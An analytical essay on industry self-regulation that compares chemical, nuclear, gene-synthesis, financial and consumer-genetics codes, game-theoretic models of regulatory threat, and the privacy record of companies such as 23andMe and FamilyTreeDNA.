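### Food and alcohol advertising

Firms can comply with marketing codes, as with the pollution code, without changing much. In 2006 large American food companies began pledging to advertise only healthier products to children. Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer compared television advertising in 2007 and 2013 and found that about 80% of the foods advertised to children were in the poorest nutritional category in both years. They blamed weak definitions of "healthy", which the companies had written themselves, and the many advertisers that had never joined.

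American alcohol producers have a more precise rule, which allows them to advertise only where at least 71.6% of the expected audience is old enough to drink. About the same proportion of Americans were old enough when the industry chose the figure, so a programme could qualify even if minors made up almost as large a share of its audience as of the population. Full compliance would therefore do little to reduce the number of children who see the advertisements.

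### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other operators, who can recognize a badly run control room and have a strong interest in finding one before it causes an accident.

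The institute gives each plant a rating and lets the industry's chief executives see how their plants compare. A low rating embarrasses an executive in front of peers whose companies would suffer from an accident at his plant. It also costs money, because the operators' mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The public does not see the ratings. Supporters argue that staff speak more freely to inspectors as a result, but outsiders can't easily check how strict the institute is.

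King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. They note that its position differed from Responsible Care's in several ways. It dealt with far fewer firms. Regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that cut corners on safety had less chance of taking a rival's customers. The federal nuclear regulator also backed the institute and could punish operators that ignored it.

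The evidence that INPO succeeded is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with. American reactors became more reliable after 1979, but the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience as their plants aged. The institute very likely contributed, since its inspectors found specific faults and operators had to correct them, but nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

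### Codes that customers enforce

Responsible Care seems to have changed how members dealt with other companies more than it changed their own plants. Nash describes a study of 16 mid-sized members in 1995. Some said the programme had done little more than make them write down what they already did, while others had reorganised their environmental work around it. But all 16 had begun auditing the safety of the firms that carried their chemicals, and a handful had dropped distributors that fell short.

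Suppliers were soon each inspecting chemical distributors under different rules, so the distributors asked for a single audit. Their trade association had launched its own code in 1991, which became stricter than the manufacturers' code. In 1995 the association expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer. After making on-site audits compulsory in 1998, it expelled another nine that refused them. By April 2000 the auditors had completed more than 120 visits and told three companies to correct their systems and undergo a second audit.

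A group of manufacturers that included Dow, Shell and ExxonMobil wanted more than the standard audit, so it negotiated a further inspection for distributors of especially hazardous chemicals. The standard audit might confirm that a distributor had a written procedure for unloading trucks, while the new inspection described how its workers actually unloaded them. Eighteen manufacturers paid for these inspections and could read the reports before signing or renewing a contract.

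Nash concludes that codes may work best when large, well-known companies impose them on the firms they trade with. A manufacturer can stop using a careless distributor, which is easier than persuading a trade association to expel a paying member.

Customers also influenced the rules for gene synthesis, the business of making DNA to order. A supplier could unknowingly help someone make a dangerous pathogen, so in 2009 the industry tried to agree on how to screen orders. A group made up mainly of German firms wanted human experts to examine any suspicious order. Two larger suppliers proposed a cheaper automated system. Large customers preferred the stricter approach, and by the end of the year the leading suppliers had adopted a code that also required human review.

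Competition between the two codes made the rules stricter, which is the opposite of what the free-rider argument predicts. The customers had good reasons to insist, since a big drug company would not want to be associated with a careless supplier, and screening added little to the price of its orders.

But a strict code on paper is only a partial success. Later checks have found that the quality of screening varies and that some suppliers have filled orders they should have questioned. Other suppliers never joined, and a buyer turned away by a member can go to one of them. The price of synthetic DNA has fallen a great deal since 2009 but the cost of an expert's time has not, so careful screening now takes a larger share of what a supplier earns. Deliberate misuse is so rare that researchers can't measure whether the codes have reduced it.

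### Features that separate the successes from the failures

The table applies the six conditions for effective self-regulation to the three best-known codes.

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | Nuclear operators' institute | Gene-synthesis codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared stake | Strong after Bhopal | Strong after Three Mile Island | Fairly strong: misuse of one firm's DNA would harm the others |
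| Few members, or a barrier to outsiders | No: most chemical firms stayed outside | Yes: every operator belongs | Partly: a few large suppliers lead, but others sell without joining |
| Visible breaches | No: firms assessed themselves | Yes: other operators' staff inspect | Partly: it takes a special check to find a lapse |
| Sanctions that bite | No: the association expelled nobody | Yes: embarrassment, insurance costs and the regulator | Partly: large customers can leave |
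| Modest gain from cheating | Varied from plant to plant | Yes: operators competed little on price | Less so as prices fall |
| Victims able to respond | Weakly: neighbours could complain | Weakly: the public can't see the ratings | No: victims might never learn who supplied the DNA |

The clearest contrast is that nuclear operators could see one another's failings and impose consequences for them, while the chemical association at first could do neither. Gene synthesis falls somewhere between the two, both in these abilities and in its record. Neither a shared stake nor the position of victims can explain the difference in records, because the industries all had a shared stake, and victims were poorly placed in each.

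Visibility is probably not enough without sanctions. Certification gave Responsible Care outside auditors from 2005, but members' emissions and accidents fell no faster than before relative to those of non-members. This result also suggests that a code needs rules a firm can clearly break, a condition the list leaves out. Auditors can't catch a company exceeding an emissions limit if the code doesn't set one. The food pledges had a similar flaw, because the companies that made them also decided what counted as healthy.

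Three codes are too few to show which of these features matters most, especially as INPO had nearly all of them. The chemical distributors' code would be a useful test because it combined compulsory audits, expulsions and demanding customers in an industry with many small firms. But when Nash reviewed it, nobody had measured whether its members were safer or cleaner than other distributors.

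## Does self-regulation need the threat of law behind it?

INPO had a federal agency behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could shut down a reactor. Responsible Care had no such backing.

Law can support a voluntary code in two ways. A government may threaten to legislate if the industry doesn't improve, or it may already have the power to inspect and punish but hold back while the industry regulates itself. People often call both the threat of regulation, but they give firms different incentives.

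### Doing just enough to prevent a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how polluting firms respond to the threat of new legislation. The firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. The people harmed by the pollution then decide whether to spend time and money campaigning for a law. If they campaign, both sides lobby and the legislature sets a standard. The firms can foresee this, so they may clean up just enough to make a campaign not worthwhile.

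Suppose a campaign would cost a factory's neighbours £3 million and lead to a law that cuts its pollution by 50 tonnes. Each tonne is worth £200,000 to the neighbours, so they would gain £10 million from the law, or £7 million after paying for the campaign. If the factory voluntarily cuts 35 tonnes, the neighbours get the same £7 million and have no reason to campaign. At £100,000 a tonne, this costs the owner £3.5 million. The law would have cost the owner £5 million, plus perhaps £1 million for lobbying against it.

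The neighbours do as well as they would under the law, and the owner saves £2.5 million. Maxwell and his co-authors set out general conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off, once the cost of influencing policy is included. The advantage over the law comes entirely from avoiding the cost of lobbying. In the example, society gains £3.5 million from the voluntary cut and £1 million from the law, but it would gain £5 million if the legislature passed the same law without lobbying.

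The answer changes if the pollution also harms people who would never have campaigned. Suppose a town downstream values each tonne cut at another £200,000 but has no organisation to represent it. The factory can ignore the town because a 35-tonne cut still satisfies the neighbours. Society would now gain £11 million from the law and £10.5 million from the voluntary cut, so the factory has prevented a law that was worth the cost of campaigning for.

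Firms also do less when their opponents find it harder to organise. If the campaign cost £8 million, the factory could prevent it by cutting 10 tonnes, and if it cost more than £10 million, the factory wouldn't need to do anything. In another model, from *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

To test their theory, Maxwell and his colleagues compared toxic chemical releases across American states. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, since people who already belong to a group can start a campaign more easily. Firms reduced their releases faster where membership was higher. This fits the theory, but those states may also have had stricter inspectors, or customers who cared more about pollution.

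It also doesn't show that industry codes helped, because a firm that fears a law can cut its emissions without joining an industry program. That may partly explain why the chemical industry's emissions fell so much in the 1990s, even though members of Responsible Care did no better than other firms.

### An industry body that moves first

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a government that already has the power to act. In the model, an industry body investigates fraud by its members, such as brokers, but cares only about the members' income. A broker knows how well a client's investment did and the client doesn't, so the broker may underreport the return and keep the difference.

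Two things can keep the broker honest: a penalty if an investigation uncovers a lie, and a success fee large enough that lying isn't worthwhile. Frequent investigations let the client offer a smaller fee, so the industry body prefers to investigate rarely. Brokers in the model still tell the truth, but clients pay them far more to do it.

Van Koten and Ortmann (2014) put numbers on the model in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* so that they could test it in a laboratory. An investment returns either 200 or 20, so a broker who lies can keep 180. If nobody investigates, the success fee has to be the full 180. Their assumptions about brokers' attitude to risk imply a fee of about 83 if the body investigates 32% of poor results, and about 20 if it investigates 67%. Left alone, the body would choose 32%, because investigating any less would raise the fee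 and drive away too many clients.

The government in the model acts for the clients and would like a rate of 67%. It can add its own investigations, but each costs 40, compared with 10 for the industry body, and the clients pay. The body chooses first, and the government sees its choice before responding. Each pair in the table lists the body's payoff first and the government's second.

| Industry body's choice | Government adds none | Government adds low (32%) | Government adds high (67%) |
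|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 1 | 14, 4 | 8, 6 |
| Low (32%) | 17, 7 | 10, 9 | 0, 7 |
| High (67%) | 11, 13 | 0, 10 | 0, 9 |

If the government were sure to do nothing, the body would choose low and get 17. But when the body chooses low, the government gets 9 by investigating and only 7 by doing nothing, so it would investigate, leaving the body with 10. If the body chooses high, the government has no reason to add investigations of its own, and the body gets 11. The body therefore chooses high, and the industry does all the policing.

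In December 2011, 168 people played versions of this game at the University of Economics in Prague. Each played the industry body or the government for ten rounds, with a randomly chosen partner each round. The neutrally worded instructions didn't say the game was about regulation. At first, fewer than half of the pairs typically reached an outcome that game theory predicts. By the last few rounds, 50% to 60% did, compared with 11% for pairs choosing at random. Participants playing the government nearly always gave the best reply by the end. Those playing the industry body made more mistakes because they had to work out how the government would respond.

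The experiment gives the theory only modest support. In one version, which 48 people played, the predicted outcome was for both sides to investigate at the low rate, because players could choose only none, low or high. Van Koten and Ortmann count those choices as successes, but the original theory predicts that the industry body will do all the investigating. The payoffs also assume a government that always acts for clients and that no industry can lobby. The experiment shows that many people can learn to respond to a credible threat, but it doesn't test whether real governments make such threats.

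The result also depends on the government seeing how strict the industry body is before the government acts. A real industry body can announce strict rules and then not apply them. To test what difference this makes, van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, had 216 participants choose at the same time.

If the government trusts the body to investigate at the high rate and does nothing itself, the body can switch to the low rate and earn 17 instead of 11. The government expects this, so it doesn't trust the body. In theory, the body then does no investigating and the government investigates at the high rate. This leaves both worse off, with the body's payoff falling from 11 to 8 and the government's from 13 to 6. By the last few rounds, 75% to 85% of pairs had reached the predicted outcome.

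Van Koten suggests a fairly light remedy. If the government checks that the self-regulatory body does what it announced, the government can believe the announcement and leave the investigations to the industry. The published version, *Self-regulation and governmental oversight* (2021), concludes that the government may also have to oversee the body's members.

Clients can be worse off even when the industry body does investigate. Without that body, clients might punish brokers who report poor results by taking their business elsewhere. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, find that the body's investigations can crowd out this penalty, which benefits brokers at clients' expense.

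### Which firms keep their promises?

The US Environmental Protection Agency offers lower penalties to companies that look for their own violations, report them and correct them. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) found that, on average, facilities that had committed to police themselves in this way went on to have fewer abnormal events that caused toxic pollution, and regulators began to watch them less closely. But according to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), the researchers found strong evidence of both effects at facilities with clean records and none at facilities with a more troubled history.

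In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied industrial facilities that have to comply with the Clean Air Act. They again found that facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their promises, and concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

The 2010 study also found that facilities were more likely to carry out their commitments when regulators watched them closely through inspections, but explicit threats did not seem to improve results. McEntaggart and colleagues conclude that monitoring may improve outcomes more than threats do, but they rely heavily on this study, so their review does not independently confirm it.

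Threats can still affect whether a firm makes a promise. In other work, Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled them out for extra attention. The violations firms reported under the programme tended to be minor, and more often involved reporting failures than emissions.

Héritier and Eckert's research on the paper and PVC industries, which McEntaggart and colleagues summarise, similarly found that the possibility of government action influenced how strict self-regulation was more than damaging public campaigns did. But more government control didn't seem to improve performance. A plausible reading of all this work is that the threat of law influences what firms promise, and inspections influence whether they keep those promises.

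The facilities that Short and Toffel studied already had legal duties, and the inspectors who visited them could start a prosecution, so the findings do not show that inspections can replace law. Nobody knows how much of an inspector's influence comes from watching and how much from possible penalties. An industry with no statute usually has no government inspectors either. It can hire auditors, but Responsible Care's auditors made no measurable difference to emissions or accidents.

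### Industry bodies with a regulator behind them

A private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), does most of the inspecting and penalizing of American brokers. It governs more than 3,000 firms and raises its $1.3 billion budget from fees on the industry. A brokerage firm has to join FINRA to trade securities.

In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) argues for a body like FINRA for AI developers and describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA. FINRA writes rules on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and the treatment of customers, but the SEC has the final say. Major rule changes go out for public comment before the SEC approves them, a process that often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. The SEC also requires a majority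 of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry.

FINRA examines its members and can fine them, make them compensate customers, suspend them or bar them permanently. In 2015 it imposed $95.1 million in fines and ordered more than $96 million in restitution. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. A firm can't escape by resigning, because it would have to stop trading. The law also lets FINRA hold rival firms to common standards without breaching competition rules.

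The SEC supervises FINRA and also oversees brokers directly. This is close to the arrangement van Koten recommends, but it hasn't prevented serious failures.

In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when competition might have cut it to 12.5 cents. The National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, was responsible for policing them. The case resembles the model of the lax industry body, where customers lose through high prices rather than theft. Thomas reports that the SEC responded by requiring a more diverse governing board that included members of the public.

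Bernard Madoff's firm was also a member of the industry body while he ran the investment fraud that collapsed in 2008. FINRA set up a whistleblower office afterwards. But the SEC had received warnings about Madoff and examined his firm without finding the fraud, so the industry body's failure doesn't show that the government would have done better alone.

Carson and Karmel, two critics cited by Van Koten, argue that the SEC's supervision has become so strict that FINRA is now bureaucratic and inflexible. According to Thomas, the SEC has compared the system with alternatives and consistently judged that its expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh its weaknesses. But the SEC runs the system, so it is hardly a neutral judge. Because membership is compulsory, there are also no brokers outside the system to compare with those inside it.

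The NRC gave the nuclear operators more freedom. It deferred to INPO's guidelines and programmes on many matters, according to research by Joseph Rees that McEntaggart and colleagues describe. Unlike FINRA, which needs the SEC's approval for its rules, INPO didn't need approval from the NRC. But the operators knew that the NRC could close a reactor.

Peer pressure was not enough for at least one nuclear company. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had pressed the company that ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve for years, with little success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The case fits Short and Toffel's finding that self-regulation did least at facilities with poor records.

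### When the threat weakens

The table of payoffs illustrates what could happen if the government gave up its power to investigate. The industry body would switch from high to low strictness, raising its own payoff from 11 to 17. The clients' payoff would fall from 13 to 7, and the success fee would rise from about 20 to about 83. Nobody would have to break a rule, because the body decides how strict to be.

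How quickly standards fall depends on the kind of effort involved. An industry body can cut investigators in its next budget, but a factory that has fitted filters to its chimneys has already paid for most of the improvement, so it may keep them running after the campaign ends. Past threats may therefore have a more lasting effect on equipment than on inspections, staff training or the time a company spends on testing.

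A threat can also fail because firms don't believe it, or because no single firm has enough reason to act on it. This may be why the British pub companies missed the government's deadline. McEntaggart and colleagues note that the industry had little effective sanction against companies that refused to comply. Because a law would apply to the whole industry, each company could hope that the others would do enough to prevent it, and a company that improved would still face the law if the rest did not. The threat of a statute doesn't solve this free-rider problem unless the industry can discipline its members.

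Online advertising shows what can happen when a government openly withdraws the threat. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for a law on internet privacy, and a group of advertising companies, the Network Advertising Initiative, adopted a code. The next year the Commission's new chairman dropped the request. Most of the members then left, according to *Many Failures* (2011) by the privacy advocates Gellman and Dixon. The dot-com crash, which put many internet companies out of business, probably caused some of these departures. But the crash doesn't easily explain why membership recovered after the Commission took a new interest in online advertising later in the decade.

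### Codes that held without much help from government

Some economists doubt that self-regulation needs the state. In an article from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, Lee Hoskins and a co-author argue that markets have their own rules and standards, which often work better than government regulation.

The British Lion scheme for eggs is probably the best example in their favour. The government publicised its concerns about salmonella but did not explicitly threaten to legislate. A fall in egg sales gave producers a strong reason of their own to act. The scheme required them to vaccinate hens, improve hygiene, make eggs easier to trace and accept regular visits from independent auditors. These rules were much more specific than Responsible Care's. Shoppers could look for the mark on the egg, so a producer who broke the rules stood to lose sales.

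Even here, the government played a significant role without threatening to legislate. Its warnings helped frighten customers away, and its later advice that eggs from the scheme were safe helped reassure them. Egg producers also had to obey ordinary food safety law throughout.

Two smaller British schemes that McEntaggart and colleagues describe rely more on business customers:

- A retail executive came up with SALSA, a food safety certificate for small producers, after finding that his or her company was spending too much on checking suppliers. Its auditors also agree with each producer on how to correct any faults.
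- The Vehicle Builders and Repairers Association accepts only about a third of the firms that apply to join. Its members' clients are often insurance companies, which can find approved repairers on its register.

Both schemes have a sensible design, but the review does not compare accidents, illness or faulty repairs between members and non-members. The schemes are better evidence that a strict private scheme can survive than that it reduces harm.

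Activists can also put pressure on firms without the state. In the model from *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, firms that face no active regulator regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts. In an article on the 2010 study, Ruvinsky quotes Short's view that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". But activists can monitor only what is visible from outside a firm, and a boycott works only if customers care about what the activists find.

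Customers have the strongest reason to enforce a code when its failure would hurt them. A supermarket checks its suppliers' hygiene because it could lose business if its shoppers fell ill. It has much less reason to check whether a supplier is polluting a river far from where those shoppers live.

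## Did consumer genetics companies keep their own privacy code?

People who buy a DNA test have good reason to want the company to be careful, because its mistakes could harm them, but they can't tell whether it is. A customer who is told that she has a raised risk of diabetes can't check the prediction or see who uses her data afterwards.

The industry still grew quickly, and *A decade of research on genetic privacy*, a 2025 review, puts the number of testing companies in the hundreds. American laws on medical privacy and clinical laboratories often don't apply to them. *The law of genetic privacy* describes most of the industry as "largely left to self-regulate". The industry's leading companies wrote standards for the accuracy of their health reports in 2008 and for privacy in 2018.

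### Health claims

In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, bought 14 tests from four websites that promised diet and lifestyle advice based on DNA. It sent in 12 swabs from a nine-month-old girl and two from an unrelated 48-year-old man, each with the made-up details of an adult customer. Kutz (2006) told the Senate in *Nutrigenetic Testing* that all 14 reports predicted a risk of disease.

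Three of the sites gave different advice for the same baby's DNA, depending on the questionnaire answers. They told fictional customers who smoked to stop and those who didn't smoke not to start. The fourth site offered products to repair damaged DNA, but experts said no pill could do that.

Two years later, three better-regarded companies tried to set themselves apart. The Personalized Medicine Coalition's *Personal Genomics and Industry Standards* describes how 23andMe, deCODE and Navigenics agreed to use a genetic marker only if at least two large studies had confirmed its link to a disease. When the companies used the same markers and assumptions in their formulas, their estimates of lifetime breast cancer risk were within five percentage points of one another for 99.7% of people. But the standards didn't require them to use the same markers, or even the same number of them. The companies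 thought it more practical to publish their methods than to give customers identical estimates.

GAO then bought 40 tests, at $299 to $999 each, from four companies that journalists and scientists often described as credible. Five donors each sent every company two samples, one with true personal details and one with false ones. *Direct-To-Consumer Genetic Tests* (Kutz, 2010) reports that, for the samples with true details, each donor got contradictory predictions for 9 to 12 of the 15 diseases compared. One company based its prostate cancer prediction on 5 markers and another on 18.

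Kutz did not name the companies, but one of them divided its results into "clinical" and "research" reports. The 2008 standards describe 23andMe's reports in much the same way, so that company was probably 23andMe.

GAO stressed that this was not a scientific study, and the report's text and table disagree about one donor's breast cancer results. Some of its examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. Two companies told a man with a pacemaker that he had a below-average risk of the heart condition he already had, but people with a low genetic risk sometimes fall ill. The contradictions between companies' results are more damaging, because customers couldn't know which to believe. But they don't show that any company broke the 2008 standards, which allowed companies to choose different markers. A company could follow the standards fully without solving the problem, as was also true of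 Responsible Care's pollution code.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the power to demand more. On 22 November 2013 it told 23andMe to stop marketing its health reports, which covered 254 diseases and conditions, until the agency authorized them. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013) gives the example of BRCA genes, which affect the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. A false alarm could lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery, and a false all-clear could lead her to ignore a real risk.

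The FDA complained that 23andMe had not shown that its tests worked, more than five years after it began selling them. The agency did not claim to have found wrong results. The two had held more than 14 meetings and calls since 2009. 23andMe applied for clearance for a few uses in 2012 but did not supply the information the agency asked for, and it stopped communicating with the agency in May 2013 while it launched television advertisements. The company admitted that it had "not met the FDA's expectations", KQED reported. It withdrew the health reports, and in 2015 it got permission for the first of a new set, on Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder.

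The law required the company to prove its claims before selling its tests, which the 2008 standards had not done. But the agency was slow to use powers it already had. Its director for medical devices told Congress in 2010 that it should have acted sooner, according to the trade publication MM&M.

### The 2018 privacy code

The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, worked with 23andMe, Ancestry, Helix, MyHeritage and Habit on a privacy code for the industry, which it published on 31 July 2018. African Ancestry, FamilyTreeDNA and Living DNA then joined as supporters. 23andMe's privacy officer called the code an attempt to "fill the void of a lack of clear legal standard", according to Insurance Journal's *Concerns Mount over Data Privacy Guidelines Set by Genetic-Testing Companies* (2018).

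The table summarises the main clauses of Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Best Practices for Consumer Genetic Testing Services* (2018).

| Subject | What the code requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Express consent to the test, and separate consent before a company passes on a person's data or uses it for an incompatible purpose | Developing new products doesn't count as an incompatible purpose |
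| Research | Informed consent before a company gives data to outside researchers or does research for publication | An ethics board, possibly the company's own, can approve internal research without it |
| Sharing | No disclosure to employers, insurers, schools or government agencies without separate consent, unless the law requires it | Suppliers don't count as third parties, though contracts must bind them |
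| Police requests | Disclosure without consent only under "valid legal process", with notice to the customer where possible | Whether the police need a warrant or can use something weaker |
| Transparency reports | A public report on police requests at least once a year | Who, if anyone, checks the report |
| Changes and sales | Notice and consent before a company uses existing data under materially different terms, and the same commitments from any buyer | How customers could hold a buyer to them |
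| Security | A "reasonably designed" programme that includes encryption and secure storage | Specific measures, such as a second login step |
| Enforcement | A responsible official at each company, and public promises that regulators can enforce | Any outside audit of compliance, complaints body or fine |

The code is stricter about anonymity than about deletion. Under the code, a company can't avoid the consent rules by removing the name from someone's DNA data, because this does not reliably hide who they are. But a company may be unable to remove a customer's data from research that has already begun, and federal laboratory rules may require it to keep some records.

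Most of these clauses are much more specific than Responsible Care's. For example, a firm that gives data to an insurer without consent has clearly broken the rule. The privacy code's main weakness is that nobody is responsible for checking whether companies follow it.

### What companies promised in writing

Around the time the code appeared, Hazel and Slobogin's *Who Knows What and When?* compared the privacy policies of 90 testing companies operating in the United States with principles set out by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It concluded that most "fall well short of the ideal". According to The Regulatory Review's *Once They Are Tested, Can Genes Stay Private?* (2019), most companies did not explain how they protected data, and the vast majority had no policy on whether they would tell customers about a security breach.

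A smaller analysis of 30 companies found that most did not meet international guidelines on transparency, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Consumer genetic tests and loss of privacy* (2018). Earlier research was less consistent. The 2015 review *Internet-Based Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing* cites one search that found little privacy information on companies' websites and several studies that found it on most sites.

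These surveys describe the industry before the code, so they can't show whether it worked. They also cover only companies' written policies. Finding out whether those policies improved after 2018 would require repeating the survey of 90 companies, and even then new laws might explain any improvement.

### FamilyTreeDNA and the FBI

FamilyTreeDNA's dealings with the FBI began before the code existed. An FBI official called the company in late 2017 and again in early 2018, and asked it to help as a good citizen, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *FamilyTreeDNA shares customers’ genetic data with FBI* (2019).

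By January 2019, FamilyTreeDNA had agreed to test DNA samples for the FBI, case by case, and upload the profiles to its own database. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that agents could then look for relatives of whoever had left DNA at a crime scene. The company had changed its user agreement without notifying customers, many of whom learned about the arrangement from BuzzFeed News.

According to Fortune (2019), Bennett Greenspan, the company's founder, said that the FBI did not have "unfettered access", and the company said that agents saw only what any other user could see. This may be true, but the code forbids companies from making genetic data "accessible" to government agencies without consent or a legal requirement, and it has no exception for agents who use the site like ordinary customers.

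Verdi and Martinez wrote in *FamilyTreeDNA Agreement with FBI Creates Privacy Risks*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, that the arrangement also broke the rule on samples. Under that rule, a company should process DNA only if the person it came from submitted it or gave permission, and an unknown suspect has done neither. The company also changed its user agreement without announcing it, which seems to have broken a third rule, on notifying users.

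The Forum removed FamilyTreeDNA from its list of supporters within days and called on the company to end the agreement. The chemical industry's association never removed a member from Responsible Care. But the Forum had no inspectors who could have discovered the agreement earlier, and it could do nothing more after removing the company.

FamilyTreeDNA kept working with the police. It later let customers opt out of police matching and narrowed the permitted uses to homicide, sexual assault, abduction and the identification of remains, according to The Legal Genealogist's *An opt-out system for police matching*. These changes were real improvements, but they came after an outcry among customers and genealogists, so the removal may have had little to do with the changes.

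Removal from the list probably cost FamilyTreeDNA very little. Few buyers are likely to have known about the list, and Futurism reported that U.S. News and PCWorld had both named FamilyTreeDNA the best DNA kit for privacy shortly before the story broke. The company was privately owned, so any loss of sales would not appear in public accounts, and bad publicity would have driven some customers away even if the list had never existed.

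The list might matter more to a company that sells health tests. Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Best Practices for Consumer Genetic Testing Services* notes that the Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society for laboratory specialists, supports consumer genetic testing only if companies follow the code, among other conditions. A company that mostly helps people find relatives has little need for the association's support.

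### When a broken promise is deception

The Minnesota Legislature's memo *Consumer Privacy and Genetic Testing* (2018) pointed out that the code had "no legal force". A company's promise to follow the code may still be legally binding, because American law forbids businesses to deceive consumers. Companies can choose whether to promise anything, but the FTC can take action against one that says it will delete data and then keeps it. The code depends on this enforcement, which is why it calls for companies to make their commitments public.

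In 2023, the FTC brought a case against Vitagene, which sold health and ancestry reports and had advertised "rock-solid security". The FTC alleged that the company had left health reports on more than 2,000 customers in online storage that anyone could open, and had misled customers about deleting their data and destroying their samples.

Vitagene had also rewritten its privacy policy to let it share data with more types of companies, and the new terms applied to people who had already bought tests. The FTC treated the change as unfair even though Vitagene had not yet acted on it. The settlement required the company to pay $75,000 and to get customers' express consent for future disclosures of genetic data.

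The FTC also acted against CRI Genetics that year, together with California, over claims about the accuracy of its ancestry reports. Neither company was a supporter of the code. The FTC can therefore act against firms outside a voluntary scheme, as long as they have made promises it can test.

This kind of enforcement has limits. A company that promises nothing about police access can't break a promise about it, and a vague promise to use "reasonable" security is harder to enforce than a promise to encrypt every file. Companies may also offer new customers worse terms if they disclose them. The FTC also has to choose its cases, and it doesn't appear to have brought one over FamilyTreeDNA's change of terms, although the change resembled Vitagene's.

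### The states copy the code

Utah, Arizona and California passed genetic privacy laws in 2021, and about a dozen states had one by 2025. Their central rules closely follow the code. A company typically has to get separate consent before it shares a customer's genetic data, let customers delete their data, and insist on legal process before it gives data to the authorities without consent.

Ancestry and 23andMe lobbied for such laws. This makes sense if they were already paying to follow the code, since a law imposes the same costs on competitors that had never joined. Lobbying may also have helped them avoid stricter rules, because legislators may well adopt a finished text that an industry offers them.

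The statutes made it much riskier to break the rules. In Utah the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each violation, and in California a wilful violation can cost up to $10,000. But neither state's statute requires the yearly reports on police requests, which are among the few parts of the code that let outsiders see what a company does.

A few states went further than the code, which requires only valid legal process for police access. Montana, for example, requires police to get a warrant before obtaining results from a familial search of a consumer database, according to *Investigative genetic genealogy practices warranting policy attention*.

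### The 23andMe breach

In 2023 attackers broke into about 14,000 accounts at 23andMe by trying passwords that customers had also used on other websites. From those accounts, they copied profile information about some 6.9 million people through a feature that shows customers their genetic relatives. The company confirmed the breach that October, after someone offered some of the data for sale online.

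Most of the victims could not have prevented the breach. A customer with a strong password still lost data if a distant cousin had a weak one. 23andMe had offered a second login step but did not require it until afterward.

It's hard to say whether 23andMe broke the code. The security clause calls for a "reasonably designed" programme without setting a minimum, and nobody was responsible for deciding whether an optional login step was adequate for this kind of database. The Forum's web page on the code records FamilyTreeDNA's removal but no action against 23andMe.

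Courts and regulators imposed the consequences. 23andMe agreed in 2024 to pay $30 million to settle US customers' lawsuits. In June 2025 the UK's Information Commissioner fined it £2.31 million for failing to protect British customers' data. The settlement and the fine came long after the theft, and no payment can make stolen genetic data private again. Customers also can't change their genomes as they would a stolen password.

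### Who could hold a buyer to the code?

23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, with about 15 million customers. It had told them in its privacy policy that it might sell their data in a bankruptcy and that the policy would still apply to the data afterwards. The code also requires a buyer to take on the seller's commitments. A sale was therefore consistent with both the policy and the code, as long as the buyer kept 23andMe's privacy commitments.

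But a company's promise doesn't automatically bind whoever buys its assets. American bankruptcy law partly fills this gap by restricting sales of customers' personal information that would break the company's privacy policy. A court may also appoint an independent ombudsman to examine how a sale would affect privacy. The court appointed one for 23andMe, which gave customers a representative that neither the company nor the Forum had provided.

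The drugmaker Regeneron first won the auction for 23andMe with an offer of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit set up by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then outbid it with $305 million. That is about $20 per customer, although the price also covered the rest of the business. Both bidders promised to follow the existing privacy policy.

More than two dozen states went to court to argue that 23andMe could not sell anyone's genetic data without that person's express consent. The two sides disagreed about what customers had agreed to by accepting the company's privacy policy. The company held that customers who disliked the buyer could delete their accounts. The states wanted customers to choose before the sale, because many would not hear about it in time or understand what it meant.

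TTAM made further privacy commitments, including limits on any later sale of the data. Many of the states dropped their objections, but California, Utah and three others did not. The judge approved the sale in June 2025 without requiring each customer's consent.

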